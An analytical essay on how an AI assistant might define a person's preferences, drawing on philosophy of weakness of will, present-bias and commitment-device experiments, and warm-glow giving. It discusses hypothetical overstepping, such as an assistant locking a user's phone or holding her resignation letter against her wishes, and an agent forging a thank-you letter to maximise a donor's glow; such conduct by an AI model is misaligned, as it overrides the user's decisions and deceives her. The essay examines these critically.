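Even a person who eventually learns everything has to learn it in some order, and the order might affect what they end up valuing. Carlsmith describes a novel that contains no falsehoods but turns the altruists who read it into egoists. The new egoists believe the book showed them the truth, but to an outsider it looks like brainwashing. Someone who read it early might interpret everything they learned afterwards as an egoist, while someone who read it last might find it shallow.

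The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes gaps in a person's preferences that reflection can fill in exactly one way, gaps it can fill in several ways, and gaps it can't fill. A system can discover a single answer only in the first case. In the second, a system that picks the order in which the person reflects on things is partly deciding what the person will value.

We may not be able to rely on Ana's present views about how she should reflect, because she may have none or they may be bad. Some people, for example, would choose a procedure that shields their current beliefs from evidence. We could instead use the procedure that an informed Ana would choose, but finding out what she would choose requires a procedure for informing her. Carlsmith compares this to using the best voting system to vote on which voting system is best.

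The optimistic reply is that most sensible routes lead to similar valuations. Nobody knows whether they do, but the results could overlap a great deal without matching completely. Hardly any version of Ana would end up devoted to eating bricks, and most would probably want her to get some sleep this week. Where the routes diverge, Yudkowsky advises leaving the options open and waiting for people to decide, which for a personal assistant means asking Ana. This rule is sensible, but it means accepting that Ana has no considered valuation yet on some questions.

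### The charge of paternalism

Suppose the assistant concludes that Ana's better self wants sleep, so it locks her phone and says it is only doing what she really prefers. It has replaced her decision with its own estimate of her preferences. In a 1958 lecture, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin warned that rulers who claim to know people's real selves can ignore what those people actually want and coerce them in the name of those selves. The economist Robert Sugden goes further and rejects the idea that people have a rational inner self to serve.

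Part of the charge of paternalism is that the assistant may be wrong about what Ana values. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant identifies her considered valuation correctly 90% of the time and her midnight taps match it 60% of the time. Suppose also that there are only two options and that the two kinds of error are independent. When the assistant disagrees with a tap, it is right about 86% of the time. Now suppose it has shown her the email and explained about sleep, and she says she still wants to watch. If her informed decisions match her considered valuation 95% of the time, the assistant is right in only about 32% of their disagreements, so it no longer has a good case for overruling her, even though it is as accurate as before.

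Yudkowsky sets a similar limit for human helpers. He thinks people are bad at extrapolating what others would want and too fond of running other people's lives, so if someone has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". He does not apply this limit to immensely powerful machines. In his view, a genie that explained the danger of a wish and then granted it anyway would be little better than a murderer.

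The other part of the charge would remain even if the assistant were always right, because Ana may have a claim to decide for herself. Harsanyi offers a way to count this claim by giving free personal choice a value of its own, V. If the best option is worth W\* and the option a person picks is worth W\*\*, the pick is permissible when W\*\* + V ≥ W\*. Harsanyi wanted to stop morality from dictating how we spend an evening, but the formula also applies to Ana. If sleep is worth 10 units to her, the clips 7 and choosing freely 4, leaving her alone is worth 11 and locking the phone is worth 10. But if sleep were worth 12, the assistant should lock the phone under the formula. Many opponents of paternalism would say that her right to decide does not depend on such a small difference in value.

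### Consent and a way back

An AI's objective can track a person's considered valuation without permitting the AI to enforce it. The most promising reply to the charge of paternalism therefore requires more than a correct estimate of that valuation. Suppose Ana makes her lunchtime request for the assistant to close the app at eleven, and adds that it should reopen the app if she insists. When the assistant closes the app, it is carrying out her decision. She has actually endorsed the arrangement, and she can undo it. Some researchers have proposed making reflective endorsement a design rule for AI.

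The reply is much less clear about what to do when Ana insists at midnight. She sincerely consented at lunch and is now just as sincerely withdrawing her consent. If the assistant follows the lunchtime statement because she was calmer then, it is again deciding which Ana is the real one. She could say in advance which of her statements should count, but she could take that back at midnight too. An override that is easy enough to let her really change her mind will also let her abandon the arrangement on the nights when she most needs it. A ten-minute wait before the override takes effect is a reasonable compromise, though someone still has to decide how long the wait should be.

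Consent also depends on how the assistant asks for it. More people would probably say yes to "Shall I help you sleep better?" than to "May I lock your phone?", and a system rewarded for agreement could learn to ask the first question. Many people will never have been asked, so the developer must pick a default for them. Infants and people with advanced dementia cannot give this kind of endorsement.

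Reversibility can count in favour of interfering. Suppose that at midnight Ana, furious with her manager, tells the assistant to send a letter of resignation. She may not be able to undo the result if the assistant sends it, but she can still resign if it holds the letter for an hour. However, she never agreed to the delay, and the same argument could be used again after an hour to hold the letter until morning.

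## What does acting against one's own judgement show?

We have assumed so far that Ana can judge that sleep is better and still freely choose the next clip. Philosophers since Socrates have doubted that anyone can do this. If they are right, people who know their options always choose the one they judge best, and the valuation and choice accounts assign Ana the same preference.

### Davidson's three principles

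In 1970 the philosopher Donald Davidson presented the puzzle as a conflict between three claims, each plausible by itself:

1. If someone wants to do A more than B, and believes they are free to do either, they will do A if they intentionally do either.
2. If someone judges that it would be better to do A than B, they want to do A more than B.
3. People sometimes intentionally do B while judging that A would be better.

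Suppose Ana judges that it would be better to sleep than to watch. By the second claim, she wants to sleep more than she wants to watch, so by the first, she will sleep if she intentionally does either. But she intentionally watches, so it seems she cannot have judged sleep better.

The moral philosopher R. M. Hare rejected the third claim. He thought that people who seem to act against their own judgement either cannot resist or do not mean what they say, and are only repeating what others think they ought to do (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Weakness of Will*, 2008). Both things happen, but J. L. Austin described a case that seems to fit neither description. A diner at a college high table takes two portions of ice cream when there is only one for each person. He gives in to temptation calmly, without snatching or gobbling, and he may well think he shouldn't.

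Davidson kept all three claims by distinguishing two kinds of judgement. An all-things-considered judgement is the conditional judgement that A is better in light of all the reasons the person has in view. An all-out judgement is the unconditional judgement that A is better. A detective can think that the evidence as a whole points to Colonel Mustard without concluding that Mustard did it. In the same way, Ana can think that her reasons taken together favour sleep without concluding that sleep is better. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare show that the contradiction disappears if the second claim is about all-out judgements and the third is about conditional ones. On Davidson's view, Ana is still irrational, because a rational person does what they judge best on all the available reasons.

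Most later philosophers think this solution leaves out some real cases. Michael Bratman imagined Sam, who is deep into a bottle of wine although he has to be up early with a clear head. When a friend asks how he can think it best to drink, Sam says he thinks it would be best to abstain, but he is drinking anyway. Nothing about Sam suggests that he stopped short of a conclusion.

Sam's case matters for the valuation account. Davidson's first two claims imply that an all-out judgement can never conflict with an intentional choice between known options. So if a preference were an all-out judgement, Ana's preference would follow her choices as closely as it does on Hausman's account. A defender of the valuation account should probably reject one of those claims. Watson's distinction between desiring and valuing suggests why they look so convincing together. The first is plausible if "wants more"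 means "is more strongly moved", and the second if it means "values more", but each is doubtful on the other reading.

### Broken resolutions

Richard Holton argues that weakness of will, as most people understand it, differs from akrasia. A review of his book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes his definition of weakness of will as the unreasonable revision of a resolution in response to the very inclinations the resolution was meant to defeat. A resolution here is an intention that someone forms because they expect to be tempted.

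People can act against their own judgement without breaking a resolution, and vice versa. *What in the world is weakness of will?* describes a smoker who sincerely admits that it isn't best for her to go on smoking but never plans to quit. She is akratic, but she has no resolution to break. Suppose instead that Ana resolves at lunch to stop at eleven, but at eleven she persuades herself that tonight's clips are unusually good and that she can nap tomorrow. She has broken her resolution, but she is doing what she now thinks best.

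Holton writes that temptation frequently works "by corrupting one's judgement" as well as by overcoming it (quoted in Liberman, *Reconsidering Resolutions*). This matters for an assistant that asks Ana what she thinks. If she is akratic at midnight, she will say that she ought to stop, and the answer is useful. But if the clips have corrupted her judgement, she will say that she is fine, and the assistant would have learned more by asking her at lunch.

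Tracking a person's resolutions can also go wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Holton's case of a person who resolves, purely out of curiosity, to drink no water for two days. If they give in and drink, they have failed to control themselves as planned, but an assistant that hid the water would not be helping them.

### Choosing for tonight and choosing for next week

Experimenters can't easily observe a judgement, but they can ask people to choose in advance and again when the moment comes. In *Mixing virtue and vice*, Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman (1999) asked people to choose from 24 films, some lowbrow (such as *Four Weddings and a Funeral*) and some highbrow (such as *Schindler's List*). For the same night, 66% chose a lowbrow film, compared with 37% for a week later and 29% for two weeks later. Some of the difference may come from a liking for variety, since people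 also choose a more mixed set when they pick several films at once.

Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009), in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, looked for the same pattern among 4,474 customers of an Australian DVD rental company, who rented 101,545 discs over four months. Customers paid a flat fee and could keep three films as long as they liked. Separate volunteers had rated 500 of the films on how much people felt they should watch them and how much they wanted to. The same customer kept "should" films longer than "want" films, and was slightly more likely to return the second of two rented films first if the first was more of a "should" film. The gap shrank as customers gained experience with the service, which is hard to explain if saving "should" films for a better time was a good strategy from the start.

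Economists call this tendency present bias. In a simple version of the standard model, a person values a plan at

U = u₀ + β(u₁ + u₂ + …)

where u₀ is the benefit or cost now, u₁ and u₂ are those in later periods, and β is less than 1 for a present-biased person. Suppose an hour of clips at midnight is worth 3 units to Ana, the tiredness will cost her 4 units tomorrow, and her β is 0.7. At lunch both lie in the future, so she values watching at 0.7 × (3 − 4) = −0.7 and plans to sleep. At midnight the clips are in the present, so watching is worth 3 − 0.7 × 4 = 0.2, and she watches.

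Many early tests offered people money on different dates, which works poorly because people don't have to spend money on the day they get it. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015), in *Working over Time*, used dull work instead. About 100 students divided tasks such as transcribing blurred Greek letters between two dates a week apart, once in advance and again when the first date arrived. On the first date, they assigned themselves about 9% less work for that day than they had planned. Their choices about money showed very little inconsistency.

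Later experiments complicate the explanation. Reddinger (2025) found much stronger present bias in an effort task when the choice was certain to take effect than when it only might take effect, so experiments that carry out one randomly selected choice may understate the bias. Gibson and colleagues reject present bias as the only source of such reversals and find that optimism fits their results too. Someone who puts work off because they expect to have more time next week has made a bad forecast and need not have given in to temptation.

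None of these experiments shows akrasia directly. Someone who plans to watch *Schindler's List* and then picks a comedy may have changed their mind about which would be better. Wilhelm Hofmann and colleagues came closer in a 2012 study by asking people about their desires as they felt them. For a week, 205 adults in Germany carried devices that prompted them several times a day, and they reported 7,827 desires. Most of these caused no trouble. People acted on about 70% of the desires they didn't try to resist and 17% of the desires they did try to resist. That 17% probably includes many akratic acts, but also some changes of mind. For example, a dieter may try to resist the cake at a wedding and then decide that it is worth having.

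An assistant could have satisfied most of the desires in that study without deciding what a preference is. The definition matters for the minority that involved a conflict.

### Paying for fewer options

Some people expect to give in and take steps to prevent it, which economists call commitment devices. In a trial in the Philippines, Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin offered 710 bank clients an account that locked up their money until they reached a date or a sum they had chosen. The account paid no extra interest, yet 28% opened one. After a year, average savings in the group that received the offer had risen by 81 percentage points relative to the control group. As Milkman and colleagues recount, women whose answers to hypothetical questions showed more present bias were more likely to accept.

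Xavier Giné, Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered Filipino smokers a harsher contract. Smokers who signed deposited their own money for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine, and if they failed, the money went to charity. Only 11% of those offered the contract signed it. Smokers who received the offer were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than the control group, and the difference persisted in a surprise test at twelve months.

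Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) studied Ana's problem in an experiment reported in *Digital Addiction*. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults through advertisements and had them install an app that recorded their screen time. The experiment covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. One randomly chosen group could set daily limits for each app. A limit took effect the next day, and the user usually could not override it immediately.

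Setting a limit was optional, but 78% of people set limits that constrained them and kept using them into the final weeks. Access to the limits reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks.

Some participants, chosen in a separate random draw, received $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. While the payments lasted, use fell by 56 minutes a day. It was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments ended and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that, so the apps seem to be habit-forming. When participants chose between this bonus and a fixed payment, 24% said they valued the bonus more because they wanted an incentive to cut down.

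### Why commitment is evidence of a valuation

Suppose Ana expects always to pick the option she now ranks highest. A set of options is then worth exactly as much to her as its best member:

value of a set = the largest u(x) among the options x in it

Removing an option can lower this number but cannot raise it, so paying to remove one makes sense only if Ana expects to pick something she now ranks lower. If she pays $4.20 for a lock on her phone, she expects that at midnight she would otherwise make a choice she now considers wrong.

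Paying to limit one's later choices is the best behavioural evidence for the valuation account because it is itself a choice. A sceptic who distrusts what people say about their better selves can still look at what they pay for. The payment is also about the later choice, while the reverse is not true. At lunch Ana decides what she will be able to do at midnight, but when she taps the next clip she need not have any view about limits.

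Defenders of the choice account can still describe what Ana does. Gul and Pesendorfer built a model in which people choose between menus, and someone who fears temptation ranks the menu containing only "sleep" above the menu containing "sleep" and "clips". The model predicts behaviour well enough, but an assistant meant to satisfy Ana's choices now has one from lunch and another from midnight, and the model doesn't specify which should take priority. The valuation account favours the lunchtime choice if it expresses Ana's judgement about the midnight one.

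The evidence against the desire account is weaker. A screen-time limit has little immediate appeal, so people who pay for one are probably not following an urge. But Ana may be drawn to the thought of waking up rested, and a desire theorist can say that this attraction was the strongest she felt at lunch.

### Low take-up and failed commitments

There is little demand for ways to restrict one's own later choices, which is surprising if many people judge those choices to be worse. Laibson (2018) calls this the commitment puzzle. Common examples of such restrictions are minor, such as blocking websites or buying a pint of ice cream rather than a gallon. Part of the explanation is that people who don't foresee their lapses see no reason to bind themselves. Participants in the phone experiment who received neither treatment used the apps about 6 minutes a day more than they predicted, even after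 a reminder of their recent use. Low demand for restrictions is therefore weak evidence that people approve of what they do.

Some people do approve of it, though. In Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), a policy brief also called *Digital addiction*, about 42% of participants did not want to change how much they used their phones. The brief estimates that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day to phone use for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. An assistant that assumed every late-night viewer was acting against their own judgement would be wrong about many of them.

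High take-up of commitment contracts can mislead as well. Carrera, Royer and colleagues, in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, offered 1,248 gym members contracts that would penalise them for missing a target. Many signed contracts to go more often, but about half of those people also signed contracts to go less often. They can hardly have judged both to be better. Some were probably confused, or thought a contract from a research team must be a good thing.

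Allcott and colleagues argue that confusion explains much less of their result than of the gym result, because their participants set and kept limits over twelve weeks, while the gym members made a single decision about an unfamiliar contract. People who used the limits more also tended to show other signs of wanting to cut down. The argument seems right, although the surveys walked participants through setting limits that matched their stated ideal, and fewer would probably have set limits without that help.

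Even a sincere commitment can fail. Most of the smokers who signed the contract in the Philippines lost their deposits. If the offer affected only those who signed, it made about 27% of them quit (3/11). The rest would have quit anyway or kept smoking and lost their deposits. Limits can also be too loose. Techno Sapiens' *Are screen time limits backfiring?* describes experiments in which generous limits may have increased use. In the last experiment, people who had to choose a limit of 10 to 40 seconds spent less time than people with no limit. So an assistant can't assume that a restriction serves Ana's judgement just because she asked for it.

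### One Ana or two?

All this evidence could also mean that nobody acts against their own judgement. On this reading, Ana at lunch and Ana at midnight want different things, and the limit is how the first controls the second. We would not usually say that one person's wish to restrict another shows what the other really prefers.

The main estimate from the phone experiment does not settle this, because it assumes that the earlier self is right. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day, but they define a self-control problem as using more than one would have chosen in advance. Evidence about well-being could help, but it is limited. The bonus raised self-reported well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly through better concentration, and the effect of the limits was too small to distinguish from zero.

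A better reply comes from the present-bias model. Under the formula, Ana at midnight on Tuesday values Wednesday's clips at −0.7, just as she valued Tuesday's at lunch. She wants to watch tonight and sleep tomorrow. If we treat her as many people, all of them agree that she should sleep on any given night except the one deciding that night whether to watch. The limits in the experiment took effect the next day, so users who kept them for twelve weeks had many chances to remove them for their later selves and mostly didn't. The disagreement is therefore much more one-sided than the story of two Anas suggests, though this doesn't prove that the majority has any right to overrule the dissenter.

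The story also doesn't fit some nights. When Ana thinks at midnight that she should stop, the judgement and the choice belong to the same person at the same time. More than a third of the participants in the phone study said they often or always used their phones for longer than they intended. Some no doubt changed their minds along the way, but it would be surprising if all of them did.

Letting Ana override her earlier decision at midnight, but only after a delay, might respect both that decision and what she wants at the time. In the phone experiment, some users could override a limit at once, some had to wait two, five or 20 minutes, and some could not override it at all. Allcott and colleagues are now working with two other economists to compare these versions. The idea is that if temptation fades quickly, users who are choosing for a few minutes ahead will choose more as they would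 have in advance. *Just One More Clip*, an economic model of short videos, suggests why a delay might suit Ana. In the model, each clip ends before the temptation to see the next has worn off, so the viewer never gets to decide calmly. A two-minute wait might give Ana that chance. If she still wants to watch afterwards, the assistant has better evidence that she has changed her mind.

### Huckleberry Finn and the chemistry student

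When people act against their own judgement, sometimes the judgement is wrong. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps his friend Jim escape from slavery. Huck believes that he ought to hand Jim over, because Jim is Miss Watson's property, but he can't bring himself to do it and thinks this is a failing. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett used the case in 1974 to show that a person's sympathies can be better than their principles. At one point Huck writes a letter telling Miss Watson where Jim is and then tears it up, but an assistant that always sided with his judgement would have sent it.

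Nomy Arpaly describes a less dramatic case. Emily has always thought it best to take a doctorate in chemistry. She has grown restless and sad on the programme, but each time she reconsiders, she discounts these feelings and decides to persevere. Her talents don't suit the career. Arpaly thinks that if Emily quits on impulse, against her judgement, she acts rationally without knowing it, because quitting fits better with her other beliefs and desires. Traditional philosophers reply that someone who defies their own conclusion has reasoned badly, even if things turn out well. That may be true, but it doesn't help an assistant decide whether to send Emily's withdrawal form.

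The valuation account can appeal to what Emily would judge after informed reflection. This works well for her because she has been ignoring relevant evidence, her own unhappiness, which a friend could point out. It works less well for Huck, who already knows Jim well and might reason carefully from what he had learned about property to the same conclusion. Brandt's test, which has a person picture the facts vividly and repeatedly, would be more likely to change his mind because it would keep his attention on Jim's situation. But a developer who picked Brandt's test because it gives the right answer about Huck would be relying on their own moral judgement rather than Huck's.

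A rule that always favours judgement therefore discards information. Huck's sympathy responds to something real about Jim, and Emily's restlessness to something real about her work, whereas Ana's craving for the next clip would probably persist whatever she learned about it. An assistant can't always tell these apart, but if a feeling keeps returning over months, in calm moments as well as tense ones, the assistant has a reason to ask the person to think again before helping them suppress it.

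## What does giving for the warm glow show?

The three accounts give different answers about what Ana prefers when she keeps watching clips against her own judgement. They give the same answer about a charitable donor who chooses to give, feels drawn to giving and judges it best to give. An assistant may still not know what the donor wants from the gift. She might want people to get help, to be the one who helps them, or to feel good about herself. Economists use "warm glow" for the satisfaction a person gets from the act of giving, apart from the good the gift does.

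### Andreoni's model

Andreoni (1990), in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods*, set out the standard model. A person with income w spends x on themselves and gives g to a charity, so x + g = w. Other people give the charity an amount O, so its total is G = g + O. The donor's utility function is

U(x, G, g)

The gift appears here twice. It is part of G because it adds to what the charity can do, and it appears as g because the donor is the one who gave it. A pure altruist cares only about x and G, and a pure warm-glow giver cares only about x and g. Andreoni calls someone who cares about all three an impure altruist.

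Suppose Maya has £100 to divide between her own spending, x, and a gift to a food bank, g. Other people give the food bank £20, and G is the total it receives. If Maya is a pure altruist who maximises ½ ln x + ½ ln G, she splits the combined £120 equally between her spending and the food bank, so she gives £40. If the government then takes £10 from her in tax and passes it to the food bank, she cuts her gift to £30, and she and the food bank still have £60 each. If she is a pure warm-glow giver who maximises ½ ln x + ½ ln g, she gives half her after-tax income, however much the food bank gets from others. An impure altruist cares about both G and g, and might maximise ½ ln x + 0.4 ln G + 0.1 ln g.

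| Situation | Pure altruist gives | Impure altruist gives | Pure warm-glow giver gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya has £100 and others give £20 | £40 | £43 | £50 |
| A £10 tax on Maya goes to the food bank | £30 | £35 | £45 |
| A stranger gives the food bank £10 more | £35 | £40 | £50 |

Economists call the fall in Maya's gift crowding out. If the extra money comes from a tax on her, a pure altruist cuts her gift by the same amount. If it comes from a stranger, she treats it as a windfall and cuts her gift by half that amount, which she spends on herself. A warm-glow giver does not change her gift when a stranger gives, and cuts it when she is taxed only because the tax leaves her poorer.

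Andreoni added g to the model because pure altruism fitted the evidence badly. One review of field studies found that a dollar of government spending displaced between half a cent and 35 cents of private donations. Pure altruism also implies that only a very small share of the population would give to a large charity. But Andreoni and Payne admit in *Charitable Giving* (2013) that warm glow is "something of a black box", which could contain sympathy, guilt, social approval or a wish to follow a norm. Strictly, the g in the utility function means only that a pound Maya gives matters to her in a way that a pound from someone else does not, so it does not show that she feels anything.

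### Gifts that change nothing

The most direct test removes the altruist's reason to give. Crumpler and Grossman, in *An Experimental Test of Warm Glow Giving*, had 144 students each pick a charity from a list of ten. The experimenter promised the charity $10, gave the student another $10, and explained that every dollar the student donated would reduce the experimenter's contribution by a dollar, so the charity would get exactly $10 whatever the student did. (In the last session both sums were $15.) Among the 102 students who showed they understood this, 57% still gave something. The average gift, counting those who gave nothing, was about a fifth of the student's money.

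Some of this giving may have been a mistake. When the researchers added a short quiz about the rule to the decision form in later sessions, 51% of these students gave, compared with 77% in the earlier sessions. Others may have wanted to save the experimenter money, or thought that the experimenter expected them to give. *An Experimental Investigation of Intrinsic Motivations for Giving* (2011) adds a treatment in which the experimenters are the recipients, to measure the desire to save them money. Andreoni and Payne also describe a field experiment by Mirco Tonin and Michael Vlassopoulos in which workers worked harder when doing so meant that more of a £15 donation was credited to them, even though the charity would receive the full £15 regardless.

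This design can detect warm glow but can't measure how much of ordinary giving it explains. A single measurement of crowding out isn't enough to determine that either, because the impure altruist in the table cuts her gift by about 80% of the tax, and so would a pure warm-glow giver who always gave away 80% of her income.

In *Why Do People Give?*, Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017) measured crowding out, which is how much people reduce their own gifts when others give more, at two levels of a foundation's donation. They paired each of 85 students with a child whose home had just had a serious fire. The student could add to the foundation's donation for books, which the American Red Cross would give to the child. Nobody else was buying books for that child. Each student made six decisions with different sums, and the researchers carried out one. In one comparison, the foundation's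 donation rose from $4 to $10 while the student's own money fell from $46 to $40. Students cut their gifts by 97% of that $6 change, close to the 100% that pure altruism predicts. When the foundation's donation rose from $28 to $34 instead, they cut their gifts by 82% of the change.

Impure altruism predicts this pattern. Once a child has plenty of books, a few more matter less, so warm glow makes up a larger share of the remaining reason to give. The drop in crowding out was only marginally significant (p = 0.07), but the estimates for individuals also suggest that motives were mixed. About 44% of the students behaved as pure altruists, 39% as impure altruists and 9% as pure warm-glow givers. In an earlier version of the paper, Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues (2014) estimated warm glow's share of giving at 4–7% when they fitted one utility function to all the students, and at 22–33% when they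 fitted a separate one to each student. The second figure is higher because a few students had very strong warm-glow motives. These students were no less generous than the pure altruists.

By the 2017 estimates, once others had given the child about $62, warm glow would be a student's only reason to give a little more. This may not apply to large charities. A charity that has already helped a million children may have another million waiting, in which case a donor who cares about what their own gift adds has as much reason to give as ever. Crumpler and Grossman note that economists have a separate name for giving to make a difference, impact philanthropy. Their experiment ruled out this motive too, because no gift could make a difference.

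### Pleasure and pressure

None of these experiments measured how anyone felt. William Harbaugh, Ulrich Mayr and Daniel Burghart came closer in 2007 by recording brain activity while people gave up part of a $100 payment to a charity. Some transfers were compulsory, like a tax, and others went ahead only if the person agreed. Andreoni and Payne report that the brain responses indicated more pleasure when the transfer was voluntary, although the charity received the same amount either way. People also responded better to larger transfers than smaller ones, even when they had no say. These results fit a donor who cares about both G and g. But brain activity is indirect evidence of pleasure, especially since the brain's reward systems respond to wanting as well as liking.

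People also give when they would rather not. In *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, Stefano DellaVigna, John List and Ulrike Malmendier (2012) ran a door-to-door fundraising campaign and left flyers at some homes announcing exactly when the fundraiser would call. The flyer reduced the share of people who opened the door by 9–25%, though it should have increased that share if people mostly enjoyed giving. When the flyer also had a "do not disturb" box to tick, donations fell by 28–42%, mostly because there were fewer gifts under $10. The researchers estimated that saying no to a fundraiser for an in-state charity felt as bad as losing $3.80, and that the campaigns left the people they approached worse off on average.

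A household might give $5 at the door even though it would have ticked the box to avoid being asked. An assistant that learned only from completed donations would conclude that the household likes giving and might arrange for more fundraisers to visit.

### Splitting a gift

Many donors know that another charity would do more good with their money and still give to the one they feel attached to. Caviola and Greene's *Boosting the impact of charitable giving with donation bundling and micromatching* (2023) asked people to name a favourite charity, then described a highly effective one that treats children for parasitic worms. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Nudging donors toward more effective giving* (2023), only 18% picked the effective charity when they had to choose one. When they could also split the money equally, most did, and the effective charity received 76% more. If all the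 gifts were the same size, its share of the money rose from 18% to about 32%.

Donors found the split more appealing when the researchers described the second charity as effective than when they described it as popular or described it neutrally. They evidently cared to some extent about effectiveness, and not only about being fair to both charities. Plausibly, they split their gifts because giving half to a favourite charity provides most of the satisfaction of giving it the whole amount, and the other half can then do more good elsewhere. Carpenter (2018), in *The Shape of Warm Glow*, provides some support from a real fundraiser. He estimates that, among donors who named warm glow as their main motive, warm glow grows with the size of the gift but by less and less.

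Caviola and Greene turned the method into a donation website, Giving Multiplier, which adds matching funds for donors who allocate more to the effective charity. In their experiments, matching gave a further boost of 55%, and about a third of donors were willing to pay into the matching fund. *Giving Multiplier after 14 months* describes the strategy as working openly with people's preferences rather than trying to replace them, since brief arguments for effectiveness had changed few minds.

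### An agent with Maya's money

Suppose Maya gives an AI agent £100 a month to donate for her. The agent knows that last month she gave £50 to the food bank after a volunteer wrote to her, and that she was glad she did. She chose to give the £50, wanted to give it more than she wanted to keep it, and judged giving it better, so the gift fits all three accounts. But the agent can't use any of them to decide what to do with next month's £100, because it still doesn't know whether she wanted the good the gift did, the act of giving or the feeling it gave her.

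If the agent maximises the good done, it should send Maya's money to whichever charity helps people most per pound, and it doesn't need to involve her. It should also move her money elsewhere if a foundation offers to cover the food bank's costs. If the agent instead maximises her giving, it should keep her gifts large and in her own name, even when they only replace money a foundation would have given.

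Maximising the feeling leads to stranger results. Suppose, as a rough version of Carpenter's finding, that each gift produces a glow equal to the square root of its size in pounds, and that the glows add up. A single gift of £100 produces 10 units, while a hundred gifts of £1 produce 100. To maximise the glow, the agent would split the money into tiny gifts, although the charities would lose much of it in processing costs. It could also increase the glow by forging a thank-you letter from a child who does not exist.

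Maya would presumably be furious if she found out about the letter, which suggests that she does not value the glow by itself. The glow in any case depends on her believing that she has helped. Andreoni and Payne similarly argue that the feeling is not separate from concern for the recipient, citing experiments by James Konow in which gifts to people in greater need produced warmer feelings. On the valuation account, the agent should not forge the letter, because Maya judges it better to help someone than to think she has. On the desire account, the answer depends on what attracts her. The letter gives her what she wants if she is drawn only to the pleasant feeling, but if she is drawn to the thought of a child being fed, it leaves her desire unsatisfied, however pleased she is.

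On the choice account, the agent needs to find choices that distinguish between Maya's possible motives. It could tell her that another donor will replace any money she withdraws from the food bank, and see whether she moves it. If she leaves it there, her own part in helping the food bank seems to matter to her. But choices about real gifts cannot easily show whether she is enjoying the glow or doing what she sees as her duty, because she would leave the money there in either case.

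Automation might also remove part of what she wants. Evren and Minardi (2011) model warm glow as a preference for the freedom to be selfish. A person with this preference values being able to keep the money even when they plan to give it away. If Maya is like this, she would value a payment she never thinks about less than one she approves each month. But a monthly request from an agent she talks to every day could also put pressure on her. The agent could let her decide how often it asks, and make "not this month" as easy to choose as "yes".

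### Sympathy and commitment

In the 1977 article where he distinguished two meanings of "prefer", Amartya Sen also distinguished sympathy from commitment as ways of being concerned about other people. In sympathy, another person's situation affects how well off you are. If hearing about torture makes you ill and you act to stop it, you act partly for your own sake. In commitment, you choose an action even though you expect another available action to leave you better off. For example, hearing about the torture may not make you feel any worse, but you think it is wrong and are ready to do something about it.

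Sympathy and commitment both differ from warm glow. Maya's sympathy for hungry people would be relieved whoever fed them, so it belongs with G in Andreoni's model. A commitment to doing her own share belongs with g. Suppose she gives away a tenth of her income because she thinks everyone in her position should, and she takes no pleasure in it and would feel no guilt if she stopped. She would react to other people's donations just as a pure warm-glow giver does. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues' example of such a giver feels guilty unless they donate a certain percentage of their income. The study's data would look the same if that person gave from principle and felt nothing.

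Whether Maya gives for the feeling or from commitment matters when an agent looks for substitutes. If she gives for the feeling, a cheaper source of it, such as an evening with friends, would serve her as well. If she gives from commitment, the evening is no replacement, however good it makes her feel. The desire account has trouble with her commitment because she is not drawn to the thing she prefers, just as someone who gives away a slice of pizza they still crave is not. The valuation account describes her easily, as someone who judges it better to do her share. On the choice account, she prefers to give whatever her motive, but an agent that knows only this may offer her the wrong substitute.

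### Counting a beneficiary twice

So far the agent has worked for Maya alone. An objective that adds up many people's preferences can also count one person's interest twice. If the total already includes what a hungry person gains from a meal, adding other people's wish that he have it counts his interest again. *Optimal tax treatment of private contributions for public goods* (Diamond, 2006) credits this point to Peter Hammond.

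Suppose an assistant that serves a town has one meal to deliver. Bo is hungrier than Ali and would gain 12 units from it, while Ali would gain 10. Ali has four friends who each want him to get the meal, with a strength of 3 units. If the assistant adds up all these preferences, feeding Ali scores 10 + 4 × 3 = 22 and feeding Bo scores 12, so Ali gets the meal because of his friends' preferences.

Sen's distinction helps here. If Ali's friends sympathise with him, his meal makes their own lives slightly better, and the assistant would leave out a real benefit to four people if it ignored this. We may still think counting that benefit is unfair to Bo, but nothing has been counted twice. If they simply judge that Ali ought to eat, they gain nothing themselves. Their judgement is an opinion about who should get the meal, which is the question the assistant is adding up benefits to answer. Harsanyi's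 rule against counting malice doesn't solve this problem, because it removes hostile preferences about other people and keeps the kind ones.

This is a bigger problem for the valuation account than for the desire account, because so many of people's considered judgements are about how others should fare. An objective that adds up valuations needs a rule for separating people's judgements about their own lives from their judgements about everyone else's. Maya's agent doesn't need one as long as it only carries out her wishes with her money.

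### Should warm glow count as welfare?

Diamond asks whether a government should count warm glow as a benefit when deciding how much to subsidise donations. In his model with high and low earners, a government that ignores warm glow should subsidise only the high earners' gifts. If it counts warm glow, it may be best to subsidise both groups' gifts at nearly the same rate, and public goods funded by donations look cheaper because donors enjoy giving.

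The argument for counting the warm glow is that preferences for it explain what donors do, and a measure of welfare based on people's preferences should respect them. Diamond grants that this has some force but doubts that it is enough. People get a warm glow from voting and campaigning as well as from donating, so a government that counted only the donors' glow would favour donations over taxes for no good reason. The feeling also depends heavily on context, and donors might no longer enjoy filling a gap in public services if they learned that the government had left it there for their enjoyment. Some apparent glow is only relief from social pressure, which a government could provide more cheaply by reducing the pressure. Diamond adds Hammond's point about double counting, and says that spending resources to give people warm glows "does not seem like a good use of resources".

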